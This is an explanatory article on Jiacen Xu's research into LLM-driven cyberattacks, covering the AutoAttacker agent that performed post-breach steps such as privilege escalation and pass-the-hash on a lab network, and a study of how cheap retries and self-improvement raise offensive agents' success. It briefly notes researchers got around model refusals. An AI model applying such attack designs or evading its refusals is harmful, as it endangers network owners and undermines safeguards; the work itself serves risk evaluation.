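# Jiacen Xu on AI-driven cyberattacks and how to measure their risk

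## Who Jiacen Xu is and what the research set out to measure

Jiacen Xu is a computer-security researcher, trained at the University of California, Irvine, who studies how to detect intruders in computer networks and whether AI systems can carry out intrusions. Xu's work on the second topic includes two papers, from 2024 and 2025. Both are about how much of a cyberattack a large language model (an AI system trained on text that writes text, code and commands in response to a prompt) can carry out, and how someone testing the model could tell.

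The second half of that question is hard because a test result may not reflect a model's skill alone. A model may fail because it lacks the skill, but also because the tester allowed one try where a criminal would take fifty, or connected the model to poor tools. It may pass because a person at the keyboard quietly corrected its mistakes. In *AutoAttacker*, Xu, Stokes and colleagues (2024) dealt mostly with the first half of the question. They built a system around existing models and had it attack a small simulated company network. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), including Xu, took up the second half in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They measured how much an attacking system improves when its owner devotes a little computing time to it, and argued that tests which ignore this improvement understate the risk.

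### Career and share in the two papers

Xu earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, then went to UC Irvine for a doctorate under Zhou Li, a co-author of both papers. These details come from Xu's personal website, last updated on 9 September 2024, when Xu was a fifth-year doctoral candidate looking for a job. It also lists summer internships at Microsoft Research in Redmond in 2023 and at IBM Research in Yorktown Heights in 2024.

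Xu names five mentors from the summer internship at Microsoft: Jay Stokes, Geoff McDonald, David Marshall, Siyue Wang and Adith Swaminathan. AutoAttacker, which appeared the following March, lists the same five as its Microsoft co-authors, so the project very probably grew out of the internship.

Xu is the first of AutoAttacker's eight authors, a position that computer scientists usually give to whoever did most of the work. Two of the others, Xuesong Bai and Zhou Li, were at UC Irvine. On the 2025 paper, Xu is third of six. Boyi Wei and Benedikt Stroebl of Princeton University share first place as equal contributors, and Joie Zhang and Peter Henderson are also at Princeton. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The opinions in both papers about where AI-driven attacks are heading are joint ones, so it would be a mistake to attribute them to Xu alone, particularly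 those in the 2025 paper.

Xu's current position is less certain. The latest evidence is the 2025 paper, which lists both Microsoft and UC Irvine as Xu's affiliations but gives no job title. A March 2025 paper on defense still listed only UC Irvine.

Most of Xu's other security research is about detecting attackers. In *ProGraPher*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) turned a computer's activity logs into a graph of which programs used which files and connections, trained a model to recognize normal activity, and flagged periods that departed from it. In *Understanding and Bridging the Gap Between Unsupervised Network Representation Learning*, Xu, Shu and Li (2024) did something similar with records of traffic between machines, tuning their detector to the patterns an attacker leaves when scanning a network or moving through it.

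### How an intrusion unfolds

Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts office opens an email attachment that contains malicious code. The attacker can now run commands on the clerk's computer. This breach alone may be worth little, since the clerk has no special rights and the valuable files are elsewhere.

The attacker tries to learn what machine this is and what else is on the network. The next step is privilege escalation, which means gaining rights that the current account should not have, ideally those of an administrator. Those rights let the attacker extract stored login details from the computer's memory or files. These are often hashes, which are scrambled forms of passwords, and on some Windows networks an attacker can log in with the hash itself without learning the password. The attacker uses the stolen login details to get into a second machine, then a third, and perhaps finally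 the domain controller, the server that decides who may log in to what. Security people call this lateral movement. Along the way the attacker may install something that survives a restart, to keep access. The company notices only at the end, when ransomware encrypts the shared files or customer data turns up for sale.

*Entente*, the March 2025 paper on detection by Xu, Li and colleagues, describes a recorded attack that unfolded in the same way. The attacker connected to one machine and downloaded an attack tool for PowerShell, a command language built into Windows. The attacker then reached two more machines through WMI, a standard Windows feature for managing computers remotely, before spreading to others. Much of this traffic resembles an administrator's ordinary work, so the detection methods in these papers use the pattern of connections across a whole network.

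Wei and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike for "breakout time", roughly the time an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to another machine. For criminal groups in 2024, the average was 48 minutes and the fastest case took 51 seconds.

When Xu and colleagues began, others had already shown that language models could help attackers before the breach by writing targeted phishing emails, building fake websites and producing malware. The part of the attack after the breach was mostly unexplored. Practitioners call it "hands-on-keyboard" work, because a person sits at a terminal, reads what each command returns and decides what to type next. Every network differs, so a fixed script breaks easily. If a model could do that job, they reasoned, attacks on organisations might change from rare events led by experts into frequent ones that need no expertise.

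### Agents and the ways of testing them

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it has to run as an agent, in a loop where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Software called scaffolding makes this possible by passing the model's commands to a real terminal and feeding the output back. It also keeps some memory of earlier steps and may impose a procedure, such as making a plan first. The same model may fail with one scaffolding and succeed with another, so a test score always describes the two together. This complicates any claim about what "GPT-4" can or cannot do.

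Testers can borrow from ordinary security practices such as the penetration test, an authorised attack on an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses before a criminal does. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the standard phases as reconnaissance, scanning, vulnerability assessment, exploitation and post-exploitation. Skilled people do most of this by hand, which makes it slow and expensive. Many researchers who automate it, including Xu and colleagues, say they want to help defenders. But attackers can use the same commands, so a good automated penetration tester is also evidence of what an attacker could automate.

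MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave, provides terms for describing attacks at three levels. A tactic is the attacker's goal, such as lateral movement. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as logging in with something other than a password. A procedure is a specific version of a technique, such as "pass the hash", the trick with hashes described above. Xu and colleagues counted 14 tactics, 201 techniques and 12,481 procedures in the part of the catalogue that covered company networks in January 2024. For measuring AI, the catalogue is useful mainly as a check on broad claims. A finding that a model "can hack" might rest on one or two of the 201 techniques, and the catalogue lets researchers identify which ones.

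Capture-the-flag exercises, or CTFs, began as contests and training for people. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately weak program or system, and whoever finds it has solved the challenge. AI researchers like CTFs because they can score an agent without judgement, by checking whether it submitted the right string. The flag is an example of a verifier, which is any signal an attacker or agent can use to tell reliably whether an attempt succeeded. CTFs are not very realistic, though, because each challenge is designed to have a solution and usually involves one machine with nobody defending it. Xu and colleagues considered automating real attacks "quite different" from solving such challenges, which was one reason they built their own test network.

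### What earlier systems could do

Attempts to automate hacking are older than language models. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition centred on finding, exploiting and patching flaws in compiled programs. Other researchers tried to automate penetration tests with hand-written rules, or with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Xu and colleagues judged that none of these approaches could both cover a broad set of attack tasks and adapt to different environments. Language models looked promising because their training already covered the common tools and they could process whatever a terminal printed. Two projects from 2023 tested the idea, and AutoAttacker was in large part a response to them.

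The first was PentestGPT. Deng and colleagues started by testing plain chatbots on 13 practice machines from HackTheBox and VulnHub, two training platforms for penetration testers. They split the attack on each machine into steps, 182 in all, so that they could measure partial progress. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard proposed each action, and the researchers carried it out and reported the result. The models could explain how to use the tools, interpret the output and often suggest a sensible next move. But as a session went on, they lost track of earlier discoveries and focused on the latest, even when one from several steps back was more promising.

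PentestGPT was scaffolding designed to address that weakness. It split the work among three modules. The first kept a tree of finished and remaining tasks and selected the next one. The second turned that task into exact commands, and the third condensed long tool output. On the researchers' benchmark, PentestGPT running on GPT-4 completed 58.6 per cent more steps than GPT-4 used directly. The model was the same in both cases, so that gain came from the scaffolding. The researchers also report a gain of 228.6 per cent over GPT-3.5 used directly, but part of that is because GPT-4 is the stronger model.

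PentestGPT did less well on live challenges. It solved 4 of 10 HackTheBox machines, for a total of $131.50 in OpenAI fees; according to Xu and colleagues, three of the four were easy and one was of medium difficulty. In a CTF contest it scored 1,500 of a possible 4,200 points and came 24th of 248 teams. Xu and colleagues' main objection was that a person still had to relay everything between the model and the target. This makes the system less convenient and the score harder to interpret, because an expert copying out a command may correct a wrong file path without thinking about it, in which case the 4 out of 10 partly reflects that person's skill.

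The second project removed the person by automating the exchange with the model. In *Evaluating LLMs for Privilege-Escalation Scenarios*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) built a prototype, wintermute, that repeatedly prompted a model for a command, ran it on the target and returned the output. They tested only one stage of an attack, privilege escalation on Linux, in which the agent began as an ordinary user and had to become root, the account with full control. For each run they created a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with a single planted weakness. In one case the root password was in a file named *vacation.txt* in the user's folder. In others, root ran a script at regular intervals that the ordinary user could edit. Success was easy to check because the agent either became root or did not.

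The researchers could also give the agent a one-sentence hint, such as that the root password might be somewhere in the file system. The hints were meant to save time and fees, and to stand in for the experience a human tester uses to decide where to look first. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4 in wintermute failed about half of 16 test cases without hints. The figure of 16 is their own, since Happe and colleagues first described the benchmark as having 13 cases. So GPT-4 could often exploit a weakness when given a hint about where to look, but was much less reliable at working that out itself.

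A later version of the study provides a rough comparison for GPT-4's failure rate of one half. Happe and colleagues gave a revised set of 12 cases to a professional penetration tester with seven years' experience, allowing about five minutes for each. The tester solved 9 without help and 11 after receiving hints for the ones missed. Two conventional automated tools, which used no language model, solved 2 and 1. The comparison is limited because the cases differ from those behind the GPT-4 figure and only one person was tested. But it suggests that GPT-4 was already well ahead of the older tools in 2023, and that human professionals can need hints too.

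Neither project came close to covering the whole intrusion in the accounts office. Wintermute covered one stage, on one operating system. PentestGPT covered more but needed its human relay. Both attacked a single machine at a time, so nobody had yet tested whether a model could use what it stole from one computer to get into the next. Xu and colleagues set out to build a system that could carry out many kinds of attack without human help, on both Windows and Linux, and move from one machine to another.

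## AutoAttacker: a laboratory test of attacks inside a network

Xu and colleagues first tried the simplest approach, asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for attack commands in an ordinary conversation. A person had to keep correcting the models, so this did not count as automation. They then built a system and designed most of its parts to fix problems from this first attempt.

### Why plain prompting failed

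The models refused most requests of this kind at first, but the researchers found a way around the refusals. The next problem was that when they asked GPT-4 for one exact command, it returned a long explanation with the command somewhere inside. A program that has to extract the command from that text will sometimes pick the wrong part.

The models also lost track of which command line they were using. During an intrusion the attacker switches between the command lines of Windows, Linux and the attack toolkit, in this case Metasploit, an open-source collection of ready-made attack code. Each accepts different commands. In one trial GPT-4 had obtained an administrator's password hash and tried to save it to a file, but the command failed because it was a Windows command and the session was still inside Metasploit. The prompt could not include the full history of the intrusion because this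 version of GPT-4 could process only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at a time, perhaps 6,000 words of English, and terminal output fills that space quickly.

Small mistakes matter because a complex attack is a chain of steps. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding and failed steps are not repaired, the chance that 15 steps in a row succeed is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent. Commands also tolerate fewer errors than sentences, since one mistyped file path can break them. Methods for making models reason through many steps existed, but researchers had mostly tried them on text problems and puzzles such as the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. That game has few possible moves, each producing a number, whereas an attacker must choose from a vast range of commands and interpret whatever the machine prints.

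### One round of an attack

Xu and colleagues define a task by its environment (the victim's machines and the access the attacker already has) and its objective. The system should reach the objective in as few actions as possible.

In one of their tasks, Pass the Hash, the attacker already controls a Windows 10 computer and wants to use an administrator's stolen hash to take over the domain controller. Suppose the system has just gained full rights on the first computer, and the terminal output confirms it.

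The summarizer first sends the language model the previous summary and the new terminal output, and the model returns a short updated summary that lists the actions so far. Xu and colleagues call this summary, together with the latest action and its result, the "situation". Summarizing keeps the prompt short however long the attack runs, but a detail left out of one summary may be lost permanently.

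The planner puts the situation into a second prompt, along with the objective, format rules and a few example answers. The model has to reply in three fields: its reasoning, the type of command, and the command. This solves the problem of wordy replies, because the software can read the command directly from its field. The model can also use the type field to declare the task finished. GPT-4 still sometimes broke the format rules, so ordinary code fixes the most common errors.

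The system now has a usable command, in this case one to extract the administrator's hash. Before anything runs, the experience manager looks for similar actions that have worked before. It keeps a database of successful actions from earlier tasks. For each one it stores an embedding of the reasoning field, which is a list of 1,536 numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the new reasoning field in the same way and compares the two lists, *u* and *v*, by cosine similarity:

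sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. In an example from the paper, a plan to gain system privileges scored between 0.84 and 0.87 against three stored actions that had gained them. The experience manager passes along the three highest-scoring actions.

The navigator therefore has four candidates, the planner's new command and three old ones. It uses a third prompt to have the model choose one, then runs that command. The output goes back to the summarizer and the next round begins. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of automated penetration testers, describes this arrangement as one ordinary loop of reasoning and acting, divided among several roles.

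The loop also offers some protection against the broken chain, because the model receives error messages as observations and can respond to them. One task involved exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. GPT-4 tried to load an attack module that did not exist, got an error, searched the toolkit's catalogue and found the right one. Its first guess may have been wrong because its training data ended in September 2021 and the flaw became public that December.

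### Fourteen tasks on an isolated network

Xu and colleagues chose 14 tasks from MITRE ATT&CK, favouring those that had a ready-made attack tool, and checked their choices with several professional attack testers. Five were basic: writing a file, gaining higher privileges, stealing credentials, uploading a file and running a script. The other nine were meant to combine several techniques, and included Pass the Hash, the Log4j attack and a ransomware attack. Nine of the 14 tasks ran on Windows and five on Linux.

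The network consisted of virtual machines on one physical computer, with no internet access. It included the attacker's machine, several Windows machines including a domain controller, and two Linux machines, one of them running a release from 2012. The researchers reset everything before each task. They ran each task three times at each setting, and a run ended after 30 rounds or when the system marked the task complete.

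Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's open model Llama 2. For the OpenAI models, they also varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next token, so its answers vary little. Higher temperatures allow less likely tokens, which makes the commands more varied.

GPT-4 succeeded in 41 of 42 runs at temperature 0, and in 39 of 42 at both 0.5 and 1. The paper claims a perfect score at temperature 0, but its results table shows two successes out of three on the Log4j task. It also states that GPT-4 finished every task within 15 rounds, although the ransomware task took 17 to 21 on average. These careless slips do not change the overall result.

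GPT-3.5 completed only three of the tasks at any setting: file writing, privilege escalation and a scan for a database service. It succeeded in 16 of 126 runs, compared with 119 for GPT-4. It often failed to notice that the command line had changed and could not tell when a task was finished. Neither Llama 2 model completed any task. Both knew too little about the attack tools and had trouble keeping to the planner's format. The formatting trouble makes their zero scores harder to interpret, because a model that cannot follow the format will fail even if it knows how to carry out the attack.

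All four models are long out of date, so the scores are useful mainly as a record of what they could do in early 2024. The scores are also coarse, because Xu and colleagues did only three runs per model. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 18 systems of this kind and recommended at least five. A model that succeeds at a task 70 per cent of the time will succeed in all three runs about a third of the time, so a perfect score on a single task is weak evidence of reliability. The difference between temperatures is only two runs and could easily be luck, but the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is far too large to be luck.

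### What stored experience saved

The researchers then measured how much the experience manager helped. They ran the basic tasks first, stored the steps that worked, and let the system use them in three harder tasks.

Reusing stored steps helped most with ransomware, cutting the task from 17 rounds to 7 and the fees to OpenAI from $4.04 to $1.70. But the stored steps came from seven preparatory tasks that cost $8.23 in total, so the first ransomware run to use them cost $9.93 including preparation. If ransomware were the only purpose, the preparation would pay for itself on the fourth run, when the total would be $15.03 with stored steps and $16.16 without.

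The other two tasks gained much less. On Pass the Hash, the number of rounds fell from 14 to 9, but the cost fell only from $3.49 to $3.24. On the password-hash dumping task, the number of rounds stayed at 9 and the cost fell by six cents. An attacker who repeats similar operations against similar machines would benefit from such a memory, but someone attacking one unfamiliar network might never recover the initial cost.

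The test also favoured the memory because the system reused stored steps on the same laboratory network they came from. Peng and colleagues compared 13 open-source frameworks on a common set of capture-the-flag challenges, and three of the six that had knowledge bases scored better without them, mainly because the retrieved material did not fit the target and misled the agent. Those knowledge bases were not records of the agent's own successes, so the finding does not apply directly to AutoAttacker, but its memory could cause the same problem on an unfamiliar network.

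### How much of the attack was automatic

Nobody relayed commands between the model and the target or corrected them during a run. In this respect AutoAttacker was more automated than PentestGPT, and the claim of automation holds. The instructions that people wrote before the run are more of a problem for that claim.

Xu and colleagues used two kinds of objective, detailed and abstract. For Pass the Hash, the detailed version lists every action in order, names the tools, and warns about mistakes the model might make. The abstract version is shorter, but it still names the method and the tool, and mentions a setting the model must not forget. Both versions therefore give the system a method for taking over the domain controller instead of leaving it to find one.

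The paper describes the abstract objective as the default, but its main results, including the 41 successes in 42 runs, came from detailed objectives. So that score mostly measures whether GPT-4 could carry out a plan that a person had already made. The researchers' explanation for the extra failures at higher temperatures fits this reading. They say that in the hash-dumping task, GPT-4 sometimes tried a less effective method than the one in its instructions.

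Their ablation study, in which they switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed, gives a better idea of how much the instructions mattered. They ran it only on the ransomware task, with GPT-4 at temperature 0.

| Stored experience | Summarizer | Objective | Successes | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Abstract | 3 of 3 | 7 |
| No | Yes | Abstract | 0 of 3 | – |
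| No | Yes | Detailed | 3 of 3 | 15 |
| Yes | No | Abstract | 1 of 3 | 10 |
| No | No | Detailed | 2 of 3 | 15 |

With an abstract objective and no stored experience, the system never succeeded. With a detailed objective it succeeded twice in three tries even without experience or a summarizer. On this task, then, good instructions could replace most of the machinery. (The third row should match the 17 rounds in the cost comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

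Xu and colleagues conclude that the experience manager greatly improves the system when the objective is abstract. The results support this, as far as three runs can. But the stored experience depended on human help. People chose which basic tasks to run first, and the system probably completed them with detailed objectives, since the paper assigns detailed objectives to the version without an experience database. Some of the guidance may therefore have moved from the prompt into the memory. The study also has no run that combines stored experience with a detailed objective, so its results don't separate the saving due to memory from the effect of changing the instructions.

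*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a later study of attacks across many machines, lists AutoAttacker among the semi-automated systems. That label seems fair for the planning but a little harsh for the execution, which needed no human operator.

Later work suggests that planning is the harder part to automate. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) added a memory of what the agent had already examined to two versions of PentestGPT, an old one with a human relay and a new autonomous one. The memory didn't improve either version's results, and it nearly tripled the model's reasoning time per cycle in the old one. In stalled runs of the old version, they found that the agent often had the evidence it needed but never turned it into a definite plan of attack. This is not a direct test of Xu's design, because AutoAttacker's memory holds commands that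 worked. Such commands may help because they already spell out how to do something, and so supply part of the plan.

The case for dividing the work among several roles has also weakened somewhat. Peng and colleagues found that single agents did as well as more elaborate designs on most easy and medium challenges, and that two general-purpose coding agents with minimal instructions outscored most of the specialized frameworks. They argue that stronger models have eased the shortage of context that such designs were meant to address. Xu and colleagues had good reason to summarize, since they had only 8,192 tokens to work with.

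### A network with its defences off

Xu and colleagues deliberately made the victim machines insecure, turning off the antivirus software and assuming weaknesses that a human attacker could also have exploited. They concede that a well-protected network might require different tools, because security products generally detect Metasploit. They gave eight of the 14 tasks the highest rating on a three-point scale for stealth, but they could not check those ratings with the antivirus off.

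For tasks that follow a breach, the researchers also gave the system a working connection to a compromised machine. This is a reasonable way to study the later stages of an attack separately, but it means the success rate does not measure the chance of breaking into a company from outside.

The 14 tasks also covered only 13 of the 201 techniques then in MITRE ATT&CK, about 6 per cent, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Some of the labels are loose. Writing a file, for example, counts as "File and Directory Discovery". Happe and Cito question whether basic file operations belong in a security benchmark. They also note that Xu and colleagues documented their test cases only in rough categories, which makes the experiment hard to reproduce.

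There is some disagreement about whether AutoAttacker really attacked a network. Happe and Cito classify it as a single-machine benchmark because each task targeted an individual system, even though a network was present. Pass the Hash is a partial exception, since it starts on one computer and ends with control of another, but the objective specified how to make that move. No task required AutoAttacker to explore the network, choose a machine worth reaching and find a route to it.

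Real networks are also less predictable. Happe and Cito point out that some attacks work only part of the time and may crash the target, leaving it useless to the attacker. Defenders may respond, and ordinary users change things while the attack is under way. In the laboratory, a failed attempt had no lasting consequences because the researchers restored the machines before the next task.

The successes are good evidence that, by early 2024, a widely available model with suitable software around it could carry out a range of known attack steps on real operating systems and recover from some of its own errors. A realistic network isn't needed to show this. The successes don't establish how often the same system would get past working defences, or how much it would help a novice, who would have to write the objectives without an expert's knowledge of the tools.

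The two Llama 2 models failed every task, but this is limited evidence because the test used only one set of prompts, one answer format and three tries per task. With a few hours, an attacker could have changed the prompts or the format, or made more attempts.

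## An experiment on how far a small budget improves an attacking agent

Wei and colleagues tried to measure how much changes of this kind help an attacking agent. They argue that auditors mostly test an agent without modifying it, whereas an attacker can spend time and money improving it first.

### Why an attacker can keep trying

They expect this problem to be especially bad in cybersecurity, partly because attackers usually know when they have succeeded. Someone who makes fifty attempts to crack a password needs only one to work, whereas someone who asks a model for fifty business plans still has to work out which one is good. Attackers also have a financial incentive. Ransomware victims alone pay criminals over a billion dollars a year, so heavy spending on retries could still be profitable.

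The paper's claim that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers" is a bit too strong. It is true of cracking a password hash. But an intruder in a company network can tell whether a stolen login works and still have no reliable signal that the defenders haven't noticed.

Retrying also requires a target that allows it. Wei and colleagues call a target non-stateful if the attacker can reset it or has identical copies, such as a program file on the attacker's own computer or a list of stolen hashes. A stateful target keeps the effects of earlier attempts. For example, a login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and a website may block an address that sends suspicious database queries. A working company network is also stateful, although Xu and colleagues could restore the imitation they used in AutoAttacker between tasks.

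For stateful targets, Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker gets one attempt, so any improvement has to come before or during that attempt. This is a simplification, because a criminal group that doesn't care which company it breaks into may have hundreds of attempts, even if it gets only one at each company.

### Five ways to improve an agent

The simplest method is to run the same agent on the same task again. Because the model's output is partly random, a later run may take a better approach. The attacker can also allow more rounds within each run, which gives the agent more chances to correct itself but helps little if it is stuck.

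In a third method, the model reads the record of each failed run and writes a short note on what to stop doing and what to try instead. The attacker adds the note to the task description and starts again. Like plain repetition, this method needs a target that can be reset.

The other two methods take place before the attack and need practice tasks that resemble the target. In self-training, the agent attempts the practice tasks, and the attacker trains the model further on the records of successful runs. In workflow refinement, the model stays the same but rewrites the procedure that the agent follows, for example so that the agent considers several actions before choosing one. The attacker scores each new procedure on the practice tasks, shows the model the scores so far and asks for a better version.

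An attacker can do most of this without a copy of the model. The exception is self-training, which requires either a downloadable model or a company that lets customers train its model further. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a plain-language account of the study, Wei warns that a provider who offers such training or allows repeated queries gives attackers much more to work with.

### The model, the tasks and the score

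Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model built for programming, with existing scaffolding for capture-the-flag challenges. They took challenges from InterCode CTF, which comes from a competition for high-school students, and from two harder benchmarks, NYU CTF (200 tasks) and Cybench (40 tasks).

InterCode has 100 tasks, but ten were unusable. Seven needed servers that no longer worked, two hid the flag in an image that the model could not read, and one was missing a file. The researchers divided the other 90 into 54 practice tasks and 36 test tasks, with a similar mix of difficulty in each. Most of their comparisons use the 36 test tasks.

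The budget was 8 hours of computing time, costing under $36, on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. The experiments ran on four of these chips at once, so the budget amounted to about two hours of real time. It covered the whole test set, at roughly a dollar per task. The agent could get no help from experts or stronger models, although people designed the five procedures.

The score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent has attempted a task *n* times and succeeded *c* times, the estimate is

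pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs. Then pass@1 is 3/12, or 0.25. For five attempts, there are 792 ways to choose five of the 12 runs, and 126 of them include no success, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 0.84. The same agent looks weak or strong depending on which figure the auditor reports. Wei and colleagues average the score over all tasks in a benchmark.

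The formula does not work for revised prompts because each attempt depends on the ones before it, so they count the tasks solved by the *k*th attempt instead.

### What the budget bought

Their main finding is that the budget improved the agent's performance on InterCode by more than 40 per cent. The increase is relative to a pass@1 of 0.58, so the share of tasks solved rose to about 0.81, or by roughly eight tasks out of 36. Because the figure compares many attempts with one, it fairly describes the risk to a target that can be reset, but it doesn't mean that the agent became 40 per cent more skilled.

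The paper's appendix gives the average number of the 36 tasks still unsolved after each attempt.

| Attempts | Unsolved with plain repetition | Unsolved with revised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.08 | 16.20 |
| 2 | 11.51 | 11.20 |
| 5 | 8.86 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 6.99 | 6.70 |

Plain repetition therefore accounts for nearly all of the headline gain. Ten identical attempts raise the share solved to about 0.81 as well, an improvement of some 39 per cent. (The appendix text gives 7.29 unsolved tasks for repetition, but that is the figure for nine attempts.)

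Wei and colleagues conclude that revising prompts carries the highest risk of the five methods, but these counts give that ranking little support. No revision has happened yet in the first row, so both columns describe the same unmodified agent, yet the two figures differ by more than one task. A difference of 0.29 tasks after ten attempts could therefore easily be chance.

Revised attempts also cost more. By the researchers' own estimate, the budget pays for up to 33 plain attempts at each task but at most 15 revised ones. To compare the two at equal cost, one has to guess how plain repetition continues after ten attempts. Wei and colleagues say that the share solved, *R*, often follows a curve of the form

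R ≈ exp(a·k^(−b))

With *a* = −0.54 and *b* = 0.40, this curve closely fits the repetition figures for one, five and ten attempts. The paper states that *b* is usually negative, but with a negative *a* the curve rises only if *b* is positive. The curve predicts a solved share of about 0.85 after 20 attempts, which cost roughly as much as nine revised attempts. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that repetition may be at least as good a use of the money as revision.

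The curve flattens because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and repeated attempts help little with the second kind. If it had a 58 per cent chance on every task, it would solve practically all of them within ten attempts.

### What helps when there is only one attempt

The gains were much smaller for stateful targets. Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 20 and then 30 reduced the average number of failures on the 36 tasks from 18.7 to 16.2 and then 15.1. The benefit stopped at about 40 rounds. In one run with a limit of 60, the agent repeated the same message from round 5 until the end.

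Workflow refinement did somewhat better. With the workflow from the second iteration, the agent failed 13.2 tasks on average, compared with 16.2 with the original, and its replies always followed the required format. The ninth iteration was no better, at 13.4. Each iteration takes about two H100 hours, so the budget covers only three iterations and a final test.

The evidence on self-training is contradictory. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 successful runs, for either 5 or 10 passes. They report, with a graph of pass@k, that the model trained for 5 passes consistently beat the original on the test tasks. But in their table of failures, the average number rises from 16.2 for the original model to 16.8 after 5 passes and 16.6 after 10. Pass@1 is the average share of tasks solved in a single run, so the graph's pass@1 result and the table cannot both be correct for the same runs.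 They may come from different runs, but Wei and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

Longer training also made the agent's attempts more alike. After 10 passes, it got stuck repeating itself on 1.8 tasks per run, twice as many as before, which is a disadvantage for an attacker who plans to retry. Self-training also used 7.1 of the 8 hours, so on this evidence an attacker with $36 would do better to spend it on something else.

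The practice tasks were probably better than those a real attacker would have, since they came from the same competition as the test. Wei and colleagues suggest that an attacker could study a victim's systems and build a copy to practise on, but they did not test this. They also did not use targets that react to an attack. They represented stateful conditions by counting only the first attempt at an ordinary challenge, so no agent had to deal with a locked account or a blocked address.

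### Harder tasks and other models

On the harder benchmarks, with the usual limit of 20 rounds, the agent failed an average of 37.4 of the 40 Cybench tasks and 193.5 of the 200 NYU tasks per run. Tripling the limit from 10 rounds to 30 barely changed these totals, but it changed how the agent failed. On the NYU tasks, the number of times it ran out of rounds fell from 131 to 73 per run, while formatting failures rose from 14 to 61 and cases where the record grew too long for the model to process rose from 13 to 32.

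The paper reports that repeated attempts raised pass@k on all three benchmarks. But the 40 per cent figure applies only to the school-level tasks, where the agent could already solve more than half, so it shouldn't be applied to attacks on companies. The confidence intervals don't justify doing so either, because they reflect variation between runs on the same 36 challenges, not variation between tasks.

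The InterCode result is only a counterexample to the idea that a single score describes an agent's capability, and easy tasks and an ordinary model are enough for that. It doesn't establish how large the gain would be for another model or another kind of task, and later results vary a lot.

In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four newer open models on capture-the-flag challenges, penetration tests and known software flaws. They found a smaller gain from repetition than Wei did. Going from 4 attempts to 16 raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 1.4 percentage points. But agents that rewrote their own scaffolding after failures, with at most 16 attempts per target, had a success rate 13.6 points higher than agents that made 16 attempts without rewriting it. On the NYU challenges, the model Kimi-K2.5 solved 30.4 per cent in one attempt, 39.6 per cent in 16, and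 54.7 per cent when it could revise its scaffolding.

This supports the broader claim that attackers can gain from learning between attempts, and is much stronger evidence for it than the small difference in Wei's own data. But the method of revision matters. When Fan and colleagues tried ACE, an existing system that keeps a written playbook and improves it with experience, it did worse than four plain attempts in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

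A larger budget within an attempt also has mixed effects. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget barely raised one model's success on Cybench, possibly because the model used it unproductively. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on the same benchmark did rise with the budget, but unevenly. An auditor therefore needs to test each model separately instead of applying a standard correction for effort.

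### What auditors should change

Wei and colleagues recommend that, at a minimum, auditors increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has. They also want auditors to assess stateful and non-stateful targets separately, because a single figure doesn't show the difference between an attacker who gets one chance and one who gets thirty. Finally, they want auditors to plot performance against cost, so that readers can look up what an attacker with a given budget might achieve.

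Their comparison with earlier work shows that auditors already gave agents more than one attempt. The original Cybench study allowed 3 attempts and the NYU study 5. In their 2024 audit of OpenAI's o1, the British and American AI safety institutes allowed 10 attempts and varied the number of rounds from 1 to 100. In 2025, OpenAI reported results for 12 attempts with o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic for 30 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these studies tried revised prompts, self-training or workflow refinement.

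So the criticism is fair for those three methods but weaker for repetition, which produced nearly all of the headline gain. Anthropic made 30 attempts, three times as many as Wei's failure counts cover. Those counts were still falling slowly at the tenth attempt, so they do not meet the paper's standard of showing that the score has stopped rising.

Auditors who meet that standard may also be reassured too easily. Fan's agents had almost stopped improving after four plain attempts, but they solved many more tasks once they could revise their scaffolding. An auditor who stopped when repetition levelled off would have met the recommended minimum but missed most of the available improvement. The minimum should probably also include methods that let the agent learn from failure, at least for targets that can be reset.

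### Why a fixed budget and no outside help

Wei and colleagues chose these two restrictions partly for legal reasons. In American negligence law, a developer's liability can depend on whether a harm was foreseeable, and foreseeable harms may include those from a modified model. Wei argues that a "bubble" of risk around a model, showing how cheaply people can make it more dangerous, is more useful for judging foreseeability than a single score. A developer can more easily foresee a modification that costs $36 than one that takes a large research team.

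Outside help is banned because if a human expert or a stronger model supplies the plan, it is unclear how much the tested model contributed to the harm. AutoAttacker illustrates this problem, since its success on the ransomware task depended heavily on what the researchers had written into the instructions.

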